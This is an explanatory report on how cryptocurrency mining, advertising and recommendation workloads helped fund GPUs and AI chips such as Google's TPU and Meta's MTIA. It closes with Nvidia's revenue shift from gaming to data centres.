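Ethereum, which started in 2015, used a hash function that depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Several cryptocurrencies adopted such functions so that people could mine with ordinary graphics cards instead of specialized chips (ASICs), as Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) explain in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*.

Each guess at an Ethereum hash required 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a table of several gigabytes, or 8,192 bytes in all. The memory of Nvidia's RTX 3090, a game card from 2020, delivers 936 billion bytes a second, enough for 114 million guesses. Wilson uses a slightly higher figure, 121 million, probably because miners ran the memory above its rated speed. An ASIC would have needed equally fast memory, so its advantage was much smaller than in Bitcoin mining.

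Mining on Ethereum ended on 15 September 2022 with a change called the Merge. People who deposit coins as security now approve new blocks, which takes very little computing.

### Two booms

The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. Miners bought over three million graphics cards that year for $776 million, according to Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market. That was about 6% of the 52 million cards shipped. AMD benefited most. Miners bought another 1.7 million cards in the first quarter of 2018, according to figures that TechPowerUp republished.

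Then coin prices fell and shops had too many cards. Nvidia temporarily stopped making some chips, according to Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*. In the quarter to January 2019, its gaming revenue was $954 million, 45% less than a year earlier. Nvidia gave three causes in its *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, the first of which was cards left over from the mining boom.

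The second boom was larger. Ether rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to $4,000 in May 2021. Ethereum miners earned $18 billion in 2021, slightly more than Bitcoin miners, according to K33's *Ethereum miners are not looking forward to the merge* (2022). Wilson collected prices of new, unused cards on the resale site StockX from June to September 2021:

| Nvidia card | List price | Average resale price | Resale as share of list price |
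|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 154% |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 238% |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 221% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 257% |

An RTX 3080 earned about $11.75 a day before electricity costs. At that rate, a miner would have recovered the list price in 59 days and the resale price in 141, so miners could outbid most gamers.

Wilson found that when the price of ether rose by 1%, the price of the RTX 3080 rose by only 0.22% and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19%. These two cards offered the most guesses per dollar. The prices of the other two cards showed no reliable link to ether's. If miners alone set a card's price, it should rise by the full 1%, because the card's expected income does. Miners probably did not expect every daily rise to last, and players also wanted the cards during a general chip shortage.

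Estimates of miners' graphics card purchases differ widely. In *Crypto-mining’s half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie compares sales of graphics cards with sales of computers. Large-scale miners buy cards without buying a new PC for each, so he attributes any unusual excess of cards to miners and speculators. For the first quarter of 2021, he estimates this excess at 700,000 cards, or 25% of the mid-range and high-end total, worth about $500 million. Thubron's *Nvidia says $100-$300 million of Q4 revenue came from crypto miners* gives Nvidia's estimate of its own sales to miners in the previous quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports Bitpro Consulting's estimate that Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in 18 months, an average of $2.5 billion a quarter.

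The network's speed is a check on Bitpro's figure. A week before the Merge, Ethereum miners were making 874 trillion guesses a second, according to Kiffer and colleagues. That would take 14.5 million RTX 3060 Ti cards or 8.9 million RTX 3080s. Either set would have cost about $6 billion at list prices or $15 billion at the resale prices of mid-2021. Miners had bought some of their cards earlier and others at or near list price, so Bitpro's figure is probably too high.

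### What Nvidia did not tell investors

In May 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised Nvidia for its reports to investors during the first boom. Its order, *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), covers two quarters of 2017 in which gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier. Sales staff, particularly in China, had reported that miners were buying many of the gaming cards. Nvidia could not trace individual cards, but its employees' estimates indicated that mining was a significant factor in the growth.

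Nvidia's quarterly reports mentioned mining only in connection with special mining cards, which the company counted separately from gaming. The SEC found that this gave the false impression that mining had little effect on gaming sales. Investors had often asked about that effect, because sales that depend on the price of ether can vanish within months. Nvidia agreed to pay $5.5 million, about 0.06% of its revenue for that year, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's order confirms that miners mattered to Nvidia's growth but does not estimate how much they spent.

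### Did the booms speed up GPU design?

If demand pull worked quickly, the extra spending from the two mining booms should have produced better GPUs sooner. Nvidia started new generations of game cards in September 2014, May 2016, September 2018, September 2020 and October 2022. The gaps are 20, 28, 24 and 25 months, and they show no speed-up after either boom. This is a weak test, because a company can also use extra money to make a bigger improvement on the same schedule. But the timing of the features that mattered most to AI does not match the booms either. Nvidia announced the V100, its first GPU with tensor cores, in May 2017, too early for mining profits to have paid for its design. It released the A100 in May 2020, before the second boom began.

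Much of the extra money never reached the chip designers. In the first quarter of 2021, card shipments were 24% higher than a year earlier, but their value was up 370%, according to Display Daily's *Graphic Add-In Board Ahipments Lift-off in Q1’2021*. Peddie wrote that distributors and speculators, not AMD or Nvidia, were benefiting from the higher prices. AnandTech's *Cryptomining Inflated Prices Affect Q4 2017 Discrete Graphics Card Shipments* explains that chip companies could not quickly supply many more cards because they have to plan production at least a quarter ahead.

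Nvidia had little reason to design a chip for miners. Suppose a new design costs $300 million, takes three years, and, if demand is steady, then brings in $250 million of profit a year for two years. The total of $500 million justifies the cost. But if the chance that miners will still be buying in three years is only one in four, the expected profit is $125 million and the company should not start. It also has to expect miners to sell their used cards when the boom ends, which reduces sales of new ones. Ethereum's developers had also long planned to abolish mining.

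Nvidia instead sold miners existing chips in another form. It released its first mining-only card in June 2017, according to *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025). In 2021 it introduced the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor line and halved the Ethereum mining speed of several new game cards to keep them for players. The mining processors used chips that did not meet the standard for game cards, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*. They brought in $155 million in their first quarter. Nvidia expected $400 million in the second, but they brought in $266 million, then $105 million in the third and $24 million in the fourth. The year's total, $550 million, was about 2% of the company's revenue.

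When the second boom ended, Nvidia kept increasing its spending. In fiscal 2023 its gaming revenue fell by 27% and its total revenue was flat, but its operating expenses rose by 31%, according to Display Daily. By then Nvidia had reason to expect lasting growth in AI. The booms may have mattered more to AMD, which was smaller and gained market share in 2017, but it is hard to trace any particular AMD chip to money from mining.

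Players and researchers paid more for cards during the booms and less afterwards. Prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% between August 2021 and August 2022, according to Hashrate Index. Kiffer and colleagues found that at least 41% of Ethereum's mining power briefly moved to other coins after the Merge, but as little as 12% may still have been mining them five months later. The rest would equal the mining power of 8 to 13 million RTX 3080 or 3060 Ti cards. Each card had about 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, enough for a student's experiments but far too little for a large language model.

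### A coin that pays for matrix multiplication

In May 2026 miners began renting GPUs to mine a new currency called Pearl. They multiply matrices of 8-bit integers instead of calculating ordinary hashes, and Pearl's promoters say the same calculations can run AI models. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) tested this claim. The software checks that a miner has multiplied the matrices correctly, but not that they came from an AI model. Basu's own program used random matrices and still earned credit. The most popular mining program contained no recognisable code for running AI models, and Basu concluded that the network, equivalent to about 320,000 GPUs, was doing no useful AI work.

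The effect on researchers was easier to measure than in earlier booms. On the rental site vast.ai, the share of cheap GPUs in use rose from 57% to 94%, and their prices rose by 38%. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which few Pearl miners used, rose by 15% over the same period. Basu attributes the 23-percentage-point difference to mining, assuming that prices for both kinds of GPU would otherwise have risen equally. Six months of stable prices support this assumption but do not prove it. A researcher who rented a cheap GPU for 100 hours a month paid about $21 instead of $15.

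The cryptocurrency Pearl rewards arithmetic that AI needs, so a lasting market for Pearl could in principle help pay for better AI chips. But the coin's price rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell to $0.61 within ten days in May, and AI companies already spend far more on such chips.

### Bitcoin chips on new process nodes

Bitcoin mining has lasted, and demand from miners has led companies to design one generation of ASICs after another. These designs were useless for AI, but the chips may still have helped AI indirectly by helping foundries perfect new process nodes that AI chips later used.

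Mining chips suit an immature process because they are small. For a chip of 0.2 square centimetres, the yield formula gives 90% working chips at 0.5 defects per square centimetre and 98% at 0.1. A designer who waited for the process to mature would save only 8% of the manufacturing cost per chip, compared with a third for a phone chip, and would lose months of mining. The chips also consist of many identical circuits, so one faulty circuit need not ruin the chip.

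Mining companies adopted new nodes early. In August 2018, the Chinese manufacturer Canaan announced a 7-nanometre mining chip made by TSMC, a month before Apple sold its first phones with 7-nanometre chips. Samsung's first 3-nanometre customer in 2022 was reportedly also a Chinese mining chip company. Such orders give a foundry some income and wafers to learn from while it fixes faults in a new process. But foundries do not publish what they learned from each customer, and mining orders rise and fall with the price of bitcoin. Mining probably made little difference at TSMC, where phone orders were much larger and steadier. It may have helped Samsung more at 3 nanometres, where large phone customers were slower to arrive, but few AI chips have used that process.

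### CoreWeave

CoreWeave is the best-known AI company to come out of mining. It started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto (Fortune, 2025). Its founders were three commodities traders whose hobby had turned into a business mining Ethereum on Nvidia GPUs (Fortune, 2024). The company was already renting out GPUs for AI, according to The Block, and focused on this when the Merge ended Ethereum mining. OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half months later, and demand for such GPUs rose sharply.

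CoreWeave's revenue was $15.8 million in 2022, $229 million in 2023 and $1.92 billion in 2024, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025). It lost $594 million in 2023 and $863 million in 2024. By the end of 2024 it had raised $12.9 billion in debt secured on its assets, more than 800 times its 2022 revenue, so mining profits could have paid for only a tiny part of its AI equipment.

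CoreWeave's old mining cards were not much use to customers training large models, who needed data-centre GPUs with fast links. The company's main gain from mining was a team that knew how to buy, install and run large numbers of GPUs, which gave it a head start when such skills were scarce. If Ethereum had never existed, Microsoft and other customers would probably have rented from another company, though perhaps a little later or at a higher price.

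### Bitcoin miners as landlords

Bitcoin miners had land, electrical transformers and permission to draw large amounts of power, though they had no GPUs to offer. A new data centre can wait years for a grid connection. CoreWeave uses sites belonging to Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that is trying to become a data-centre operator, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets*.

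The deals grew much larger in 2026. In June the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in the miner Genesis Digital Assets, whose sites it plans to convert into AI data centres (Amir, 2026, *A top data center provider is spending $500 million*). In July TeraWulf announced a 20-year, $19 billion lease to Anthropic for a site in Kentucky that had faced opposition (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*). Riot Platforms has leased 191 megawatts at Rockdale, Texas, to Anthropic for 20 years and $9.1 billion (Insider Monkey, *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)*).

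Some miners are now removing working machines to make room for AI hardware. On 27 November 2026, Hut 8 gave American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls, 45 days' notice to vacate about 200 megawatts of capacity. Hut 8 will pay about $243 million in compensation, or $1.2 million per megawatt, according to Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-generated article that cites company filings.

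A rough calculation shows why this can make sense. American Bitcoin's machines there make 14.9 × 10¹⁸ guesses a second. Assuming all Bitcoin miners together make 10²¹ guesses a second, these machines win 1.49% of the 450 new bitcoins a day. At the early December price of about $56,000, that is $137 million a year, or $690,000 per megawatt, before electricity costs. Riot's lease brings in an average of $2.4 million per megawatt a year.

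A miner that rents its site to an AI company has to spend much more on the site than mining requires. Mining ASICs can run in a simple shed and be switched off when electricity is expensive, while an AI data centre needs heavy cooling, fast data links and a nearly uninterrupted power supply. The conversion therefore saves the AI company little construction work, but it provides an earlier connection to the grid. That may save a year or more when the company can already buy chips but has nowhere to plug them in.

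## Web search, advertising and recommendation

Companies that sell advertising had a steadier reason to buy computing than cryptocurrency miners did, because better predictions brought them more money every day. Suppose a search engine has room for one more advert. One advertiser pays $2 per click and 1% of users would click, so the advert earns an average of 2 cents each time it appears. Another pays 50 cents per click, but 5% would click, so that advert earns 2.5 cents. To choose correctly, the search engine has to estimate both percentages for this user and this search. At a company with $50 billion in annual advertising sales, a model that raised revenue by 1% would bring in an extra $500 million a year, about as much as it costs to design one of today's most expensive chips.

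Google and Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) ran neural networks on a large scale years before chatbots earned any money. Google designed a chip for these networks, while Meta bought GPUs to recommend short videos and later used GPUs to train language models.

### Three minutes of voice search a day

Google's engineers had discussed using GPUs, FPGAs and ASICs in its data centres since 2006. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that few programs could use such hardware, and that those could run for free on spare capacity Google already owned.

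Google reconsidered its data-centre hardware in 2013. It had begun to recognise speech with deep neural networks, which need far more arithmetic than older methods. It projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors.

Google bought GPUs for training and started an urgent project to design its own chip for inference, the running of trained networks. It aimed for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. Engineers designed, tested, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, and it was running in Google's data centres in 2015. To save time, they left out many energy-saving features and put the chip on a card that fitted into a disk-drive slot in existing servers.

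They also used less precise numbers. Training generally needed numbers with a fractional part, but 8-bit integers are usually good enough for inference. Multiplying two 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers.

### How the grid of multipliers works

The TPU's main component is a grid of 65,536 cells (256 × 256). Each cell holds one weight of the neural network, and each column calculates the sum for one neuron. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock cycle. A cell multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the product to the sum from the cell above, and passes the result down.

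For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and 3, and inputs 4 and 5. At the first tick, the upper cell calculates 4 × 2 = 8 and passes the result down. The second input enters one tick later, so it reaches the lower cell at the same time as the 8, and that cell calculates 5 × 3 + 8 = 23. Meanwhile, the first input has moved to the next column, where another neuron uses it.

This is a systolic array, like the one in Siemens's SYNAPSE-1. The chip reads each input from its internal memory once and uses it 256 times, which saves power because reading from a large memory takes much more energy than multiplying. The clock ticks 700 million times a second, which gives

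65,536 cells × 2 operations × 700 million = 92 trillion operations a second

The grid can run at this speed only if new weights arrive in time. It holds 65,536 weights and most networks have millions, so the chip has to keep replacing them. The chip's external memory delivers 34 billion bytes a second, so loading a new set takes 1.9 millionths of a second, or about 1,350 ticks. The grid can start work on one more example in each tick, so to stay busy it needs a batch of about 1,350 examples for every set of weights. Google's most-used type of network ran in batches of about 200, which would keep the grid busy at most 15% of the time. Measurements of one such network showed the grid was busy 12.7% of the time.

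### How the TPU compared with processors and GPUs

Google could not simply collect larger batches, because users were waiting. The developers of one network required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. Jouppi and colleagues measured how many predictions each chip could make per second at about that limit:

| Chip | Examples per batch | Predictions per second | Share of the chip's highest measured rate |
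|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Haswell processor | 16 | 5,482 | 42% |
| One of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card | 16 | 13,461 | 37% |
| TPU | 200 | 225,000 | 80% |

Many features of ordinary processors and GPUs raise their average speed but make the time for any single answer less predictable. The TPU had almost none of these features, and its control circuits took up only 2% of the chip.

Across six networks, weighted by how much Google used each type, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the Intel processor and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Its advantage over the GPU ranged from no faster on one network to 60 times as fast on another. The whole TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as the GPU server.

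The comparison somewhat favored the TPU. Jouppi and colleagues, who worked for Google, compared 8-bit arithmetic on the TPU with floating-point arithmetic on the K80. They excluded a newer generation of GPUs that Nvidia already sold because it lacked the error correction Google required. But the TPU's lead was large enough that it would still have been ahead of a much faster GPU.

The TPU's designers also calculated that, with a little more time, they could have made the chip about three times as fast on Google's mix of networks by connecting it to GDDR5, the fast memory used on graphics cards. Even a chip designed only for AI could therefore have gained from a component that game players had helped pay for.

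### Why Google did not need customers

Google keeps its chip prices secret, but a calculation with hypothetical prices shows why it could pay the fixed cost alone. One TPU did the work of 15.3 GPUs, or almost eight K80 cards. If each card cost $4,000 and each additional TPU cost $1,000 to make, each TPU would have saved Google about $29,600. Google would then have needed only about 2,700 TPUs to recover a fixed cost of $80 million, which is Thompson and Spanuth's estimate for a leading-edge chip. If writing software for the chip tripled the fixed cost, Google would have needed about 8,100 TPUs.

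These volumes are far below the 27,000 chips that Thompson and Spanuth calculated for a tenfold speed-up, because each TPU replaced hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars. To double its data centres with ordinary processors, Google would have needed the equivalent of many more than 8,100 TPUs, so it could be confident of using enough of the chips.

A start-up would have had to raise the $80 million before it knew whether customers would buy its chip and rewrite their software for it. Makers of neural network chips had faced the same uncertainty in the early 1990s. Google controlled both the chip and the programs. Its six test networks, written with its TensorFlow software, had only 5,600 lines of code in total. At the $11 a line that Thompson and Spanuth assume, rewriting all of them would have cost about $62,000. The much longer programs around these networks could stay on ordinary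 processors.

Voice search had justified the project, but other Google services could use the chip too. In July 2016, the simplest type of neural network made up 61% of the TPUs' work. One of the networks tested of this type was RankBrain, which helped rank search results. Networks for sequences such as sentences made up another 29%, and image networks only 5%.

### What a recommendation model computes

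Social networks, video services and online shops use neural networks to choose what each person sees. The model usually predicts the probability of an event, such as a click, and the service shows the items with the highest probabilities, according to *Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers* (2018). To predict whether someone will watch a video, for example, a typical model works like this:

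1. It looks up the user, the video and other items, such as the last 50 videos the user watched, in large tables. Each row is a list of perhaps 128 numbers that describe one item. Training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the model.
2. It adds up rows of the same kind, so that the 50 earlier videos become a single list of 128 numbers.
3. It combines these lists with ordinary measurements, such as the time of day, and passes them through a fairly small neural network.
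4. The network outputs the probability that the user will watch.

Engineers call these embedding tables. *MTrainS* (2023) gives a formula for the memory they need:

memory = T × H × D × p

T is the number of tables, H the average number of rows in each, D the number of values per row, and p the bytes per value. With 40 tables of 50 million rows, 128 values per row and four bytes per value, the total is about a trillion bytes, or a terabyte. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a tenth of that.

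Adding up the rows takes little arithmetic. A row of 128 four-byte numbers occupies 512 bytes and requires 128 additions, or one for every four bytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can read 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, enough for 2 trillion of these additions. It can perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so more than 99.9% of that capacity would go unused during the look-ups.

Larger batches do not solve this, because different users need different rows. The rows are also scattered across the tables, so the chip cannot fetch one block and reuse it, as it does when multiplying matrices. According to *RecSSD* (2021), look-ups involve too little arithmetic to run efficiently on systolic arrays and similar accelerators. A TPU-like grid suits only the third step.

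Language models make much heavier use of their weights than recommendation models do. A basic language model uses nearly all of its weights for every word, and during training the chip can use each weight it fetches for thousands of words. A recommendation model can have over 99% of its weights in embedding tables and use a tiny fraction of them for each prediction. The difference is smaller when a language model writes an answer, because it produces one word at a time and the chip spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

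The tables also grew quickly. In 2019, a single Facebook model's tables took up to tens of gigabytes, according to *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019). By 2022, large models needed tens of terabytes and had outgrown GPU memory, according to *RecShard* (2022). Engineers tried several alternatives. On Facebook's Zion servers, the best place for the tables was the server's ordinary memory, which is slower than a GPU's but much larger. *RecSSD* describes storing them on flash drives, and *RecNMP* (2019) proposes adding up the rows inside the memory modules, so that only the sums travel to the processor.

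Companies can also divide the tables among many chips, but then each chip constantly needs rows stored on others. Ten terabytes of tables would fill 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and every GPU would have to exchange data with the other 124 at each training step. This communication took up more of the training time as models grew, according to *HCCL* (2026), which describes Meta's software for handling it.

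Recommendation was a large market for computing before language models. More than half of Facebook's computing for AI training went to recommendation models in 2020, according to *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* (2020). The capacity Facebook used to train them had quadrupled in 18 months.

### Meta's GPUs for short videos

Meta needed much more computing when it began to compete with TikTok, ByteDance's short-video app. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user followed. For Reels, its own short videos, Meta also wanted to recommend videos from strangers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said this raised the number of items it might show a user from thousands to hundreds of millions.

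In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a podcast interview from April 2024, Patel asked how Zuckerberg had known in 2022 to buy Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Zuckerberg answered that a lack of computing power had kept Meta from catching up with TikTok as fast as he wanted. He decided to order enough GPUs for Reels and the company's other feeds, and added, "But let's also double that." He expected Meta to need the extra GPUs to train large models of some kind, probably related to content.

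The person who made the decision recalled this about a year and a half after it turned out well. Mellor (2022) reported that October, in *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend*, that Zuckerberg admitted having missed the shift to videos chosen by AI. Her report confirms that Meta was trying to catch up, but not that it deliberately ordered twice what Reels needed.

By April 2024 Meta had two clusters of 22,000 to 24,000 GPUs each for training its largest models, including the Llama 3 language models. The value of owning such a cluster is easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of one. The version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed

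6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If each H100 achieved 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, 24,000 of them could finish in eight days. A company with 1,000 would need six months.

Most of Meta's GPUs still served its older business. Patel mentioned a total of 350,000 by the end of 2024, which Zuckerberg said was the whole fleet. The two large clusters would make up at most 14% of it. Many of the other GPUs trained models for Reels and the feeds or ran finished models for Meta's users.

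Without Reels, Meta would probably still have trained language models. It had a research laboratory, plenty of money and, from late 2022, the example of ChatGPT. It trained its first two generations of Llama on the older A100. But it would have had to order most of its H100s in 2023, when other companies were ordering them too, so Llama 3 might have come out months later or been smaller. Meta could switch its extra GPUs to language models only because Nvidia had made them for many kinds of work. Chips suited only to recommendation would have been of little use for training Llama.

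### Meta's own chips

Meta designed the MTIA 200, presented in April 2024, solely to run recommendation models, and the chip needed only 90 watts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts internally developed AI chips for inference workloads* (2026). Meta (2026) says it uses hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips to choose posts and adverts, at a much lower cost than general-purpose chips. Like Google, Meta has enough work of its own to spread the fixed cost of developing chips without selling them.

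The next chip, the MTIA 300, trains recommendation models. On a GPU, exchanging data with other chips uses some of the same circuits as training, so each slows the other down. Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026) explain in *MTIA 300* that Meta instead put 12 network connections into the chip's package and added 16 small engines that only handle communication. Exchanging data during large matrix multiplications slowed them by less than 0.5%.

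Meta then adapted the design for language models. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026) describes three successors to the MTIA 300, the 400, 450 and 500. From the 300 to the 500, arithmetic speed rises 25-fold and memory speed 4.5-fold. Part of the gain in arithmetic comes from using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, but one would expect arithmetic speed to grow more than memory speed in a move to language models. Meta kept the built-in communication circuits because language models also run on many chips. It doubled the memory speed between the 400 and the 450 because it considers memory speed the most important factor in running these models. The most advanced of the new chips can draw 1,700 watts.

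Advertising paid for a design that Meta could partly reuse for language models. Most of the benefit is still to come, because the MTIA 450 and 500 are not due in large numbers until 2027. Meta has also struggled to produce a chip for training generative AI, according to a March 2026 news report on LexisNexis. It still relies heavily on Nvidia, and in February 2026 it announced a deal for six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to Techzine's *Meta shifts to AI inference with its future chips*.

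### Google starts selling TPUs

Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, could train networks as well as run them, and Google soon began renting TPUs to its cloud customers. The eighth generation, introduced in April 2026, has one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and one for inference, the TPU 8i. Google says that the 8t trains models up to 2.7 times as fast as the previous generation and that the 8i provides 80% more inference per dollar.

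In November Google added two more systems, the TPU 8tx and the TPU 8i Max, neither of which contains a new chip (Rijo, 2026, *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers*). The 8tx is a version of the 8t that keeps data encrypted for regulated industries, and the 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for models that must keep a lot of text in memory. This lets Google serve more kinds of customers without paying for another chip design.

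Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including AI laboratories, trading firms, retailers and universities. Some now install the chips in their own buildings. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Google first delivered TPUs to these customers in the second quarter of 2026, but that the deliveries had brought in little revenue by July and Google was keeping most TPUs for itself or its cloud. Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud in 2027 (Hale, 2026, *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*).

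Meta now also runs AI models on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. New software lets TPUs run models written in PyTorch, the programming framework Meta created, with little rewriting. Google did not need outside customers to justify the first TPU, but those customers can now share the fixed cost of later TPUs.

### Was this already demand for AI?

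Google and Meta bought this hardware to run neural networks, so the case arguably does not show another market paying for AI. That objection largely holds for the TPU. Google's advertisers and users wanted customers and answers rather than AI itself, but Google chose every feature of the chip for AI. The TPU is better evidence that AI could pay for its own chips once it was useful to a large, profitable company.

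Google's demand for the TPU depended on earlier spending by game players. Jouppi and colleagues credit GPUs with providing the computing needed to develop deep networks, and Google used GPUs for training while it designed its own chip. Without cheap graphics cards, speech recognition might not have improved enough by 2013 for Google to worry about how much computing it would need if people used voice search for three minutes a day.

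The objection is weaker for Meta's GPUs. Recommendation and language models are both AI, but they need different computing, and few Reels viewers were asking for a chatbot. Advertising also paid for research with no immediate product. Zuckerberg describes Meta's AI laboratory, founded about ten years before the interview, as a research group whose ideas would improve everything the company did. Meta developed PyTorch, and Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Other companies and universities could use both without buying advertising or TPUs.

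Without advertising companies, AI developers would probably still have had suitable chips, because OpenAI trained its early GPT models on Nvidia's GPUs. But they might have lacked some of the research and software for several years, since few other businesses could pay so many AI researchers before the work earned money.

Advertising still brings in much of Google's revenue, but no longer enough to cover its investment. In the third quarter of 2026, its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.6 billion, including $63.4 billion from search and related services, which earn most of their money from adverts, and $30.7 billion from the cloud business (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Alphabet's capital spending, much of it on computing, was $51.4 billion, or 121% of its cash from operations (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn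 despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). The company also raised $12.4 billion by selling shares and borrowed $28.7 billion.

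## AI as the largest buyer, and what that did to gaming hardware

Orders from large internet companies, and later from AI developers, made gaming a small part of Nvidia's business. Its founders set out in 1993 to make 3D graphics for computer games and multimedia, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026). Gaming supplied 59% of its revenue in the fiscal year ending January 2017 and 7% in fiscal 2026. AI companies now usually outcompete players for memory chips. But players also benefit from AI, because neural networks draw most of the pixels in some new games.

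### Tensor cores and who could pay for them

The V100, Nvidia's data-centre GPU of 2017, was its first chip with circuits designed specifically for neural networks. Each of its 640 tensor cores multiplies two 4 × 4 tables of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third table. This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, and a tensor core completes that many in every clock cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles a second, the chip's peak speed is

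640 tensor cores × 128 operations × 1.53 billion = 125 trillion operations a second

The V100's 5,120 ordinary processors reached 15.7 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. Games had no use for tensor cores in 2017.

Money from players still mattered when Nvidia developed the V100. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the chip's research and development budget at about $3 billion when he presented it. In the fiscal year that had just ended, Nvidia's data-centre sales were $830 million and its gaming sales $4.06 billion, according to its *FY2019 10-K*. Even if the $3 billion included work shared with other products, data-centre customers could not have paid for it in advance. Data-centre revenue then rose by 133% in fiscal 2018, partly because cloud companies wanted to train neural networks, and by another 52% in fiscal 2019, when Nvidia was selling the V100.

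One can estimate when these customers alone could have supported Nvidia by assuming that data-centre products left the same share of revenue after production costs as the company's products did on average. In fiscal 2019 that share was 61.2%, which leaves $1.8 billion of the $2.9 billion in data-centre revenue, less than the $2.4 billion Nvidia spent on research and development that year. In fiscal 2021 the share was 65.6%, which leaves $4.4 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* lists total operating expenses of $4.1 billion for fiscal 2021, excluding items such as shares given to employees.

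From about 2020, data-centre customers could have paid for Nvidia's research. AI customers alone probably reached that point somewhat later, because data-centre revenue also comes from supercomputer centres and ordinary networking equipment.

### When data centres overtook games

Nvidia's data-centre revenue first exceeded its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2020 (Smith, 2020, *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings*). Data-centre revenue had grown by 167% in a year to $1.75 billion, and much of the increase came from Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which made InfiniBand equipment. Without Mellanox, gaming would still have been ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Record Q2 Revenue*.

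The table gives revenue in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* and *Segment Information*. The total for fiscal 2020 comes from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Releases Q4 FY2020 Earnings*.

| Fiscal year, ending in January | Gaming | Data centres | Total | Data-centre share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 12% |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 20% |
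| 2019 | 6.2 | 2.9 | 11.7 | 25% |
| 2020 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 | 27% |
| 2021 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 40% |
| 2022 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 26.9 | 39% |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 27.0 | 56% |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 47.5 | 60.9 | 78% |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 115.2 | 130.5 | 88% |
| 2026 | 16.0 | 193.7 | 215.9 | 90% |
| 2027, first nine months | not reported | 271.8 | 293.6 | 93% |

Data-centre revenue overtook gaming revenue on a full-year basis in fiscal 2023, when the second mining boom ended and gaming revenue fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before that year closed, so its effect appears in the next row, where data-centre revenue more than triples. Gaming revenue still grew by 77% between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, while data-centre revenue grew almost 13-fold.

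Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in May 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). It combined game cards and console chips with workstations, robots, cars and telephone base stations in a category called Edge Computing, which brought in $6.4 billion in the quarter to April. Andreadis (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming* that the next quarterly report mentioned neither gaming nor GeForce. Our World in Data now combines gaming with the other small categories in earlier years too, to keep its chart of Nvidia's revenue consistent.

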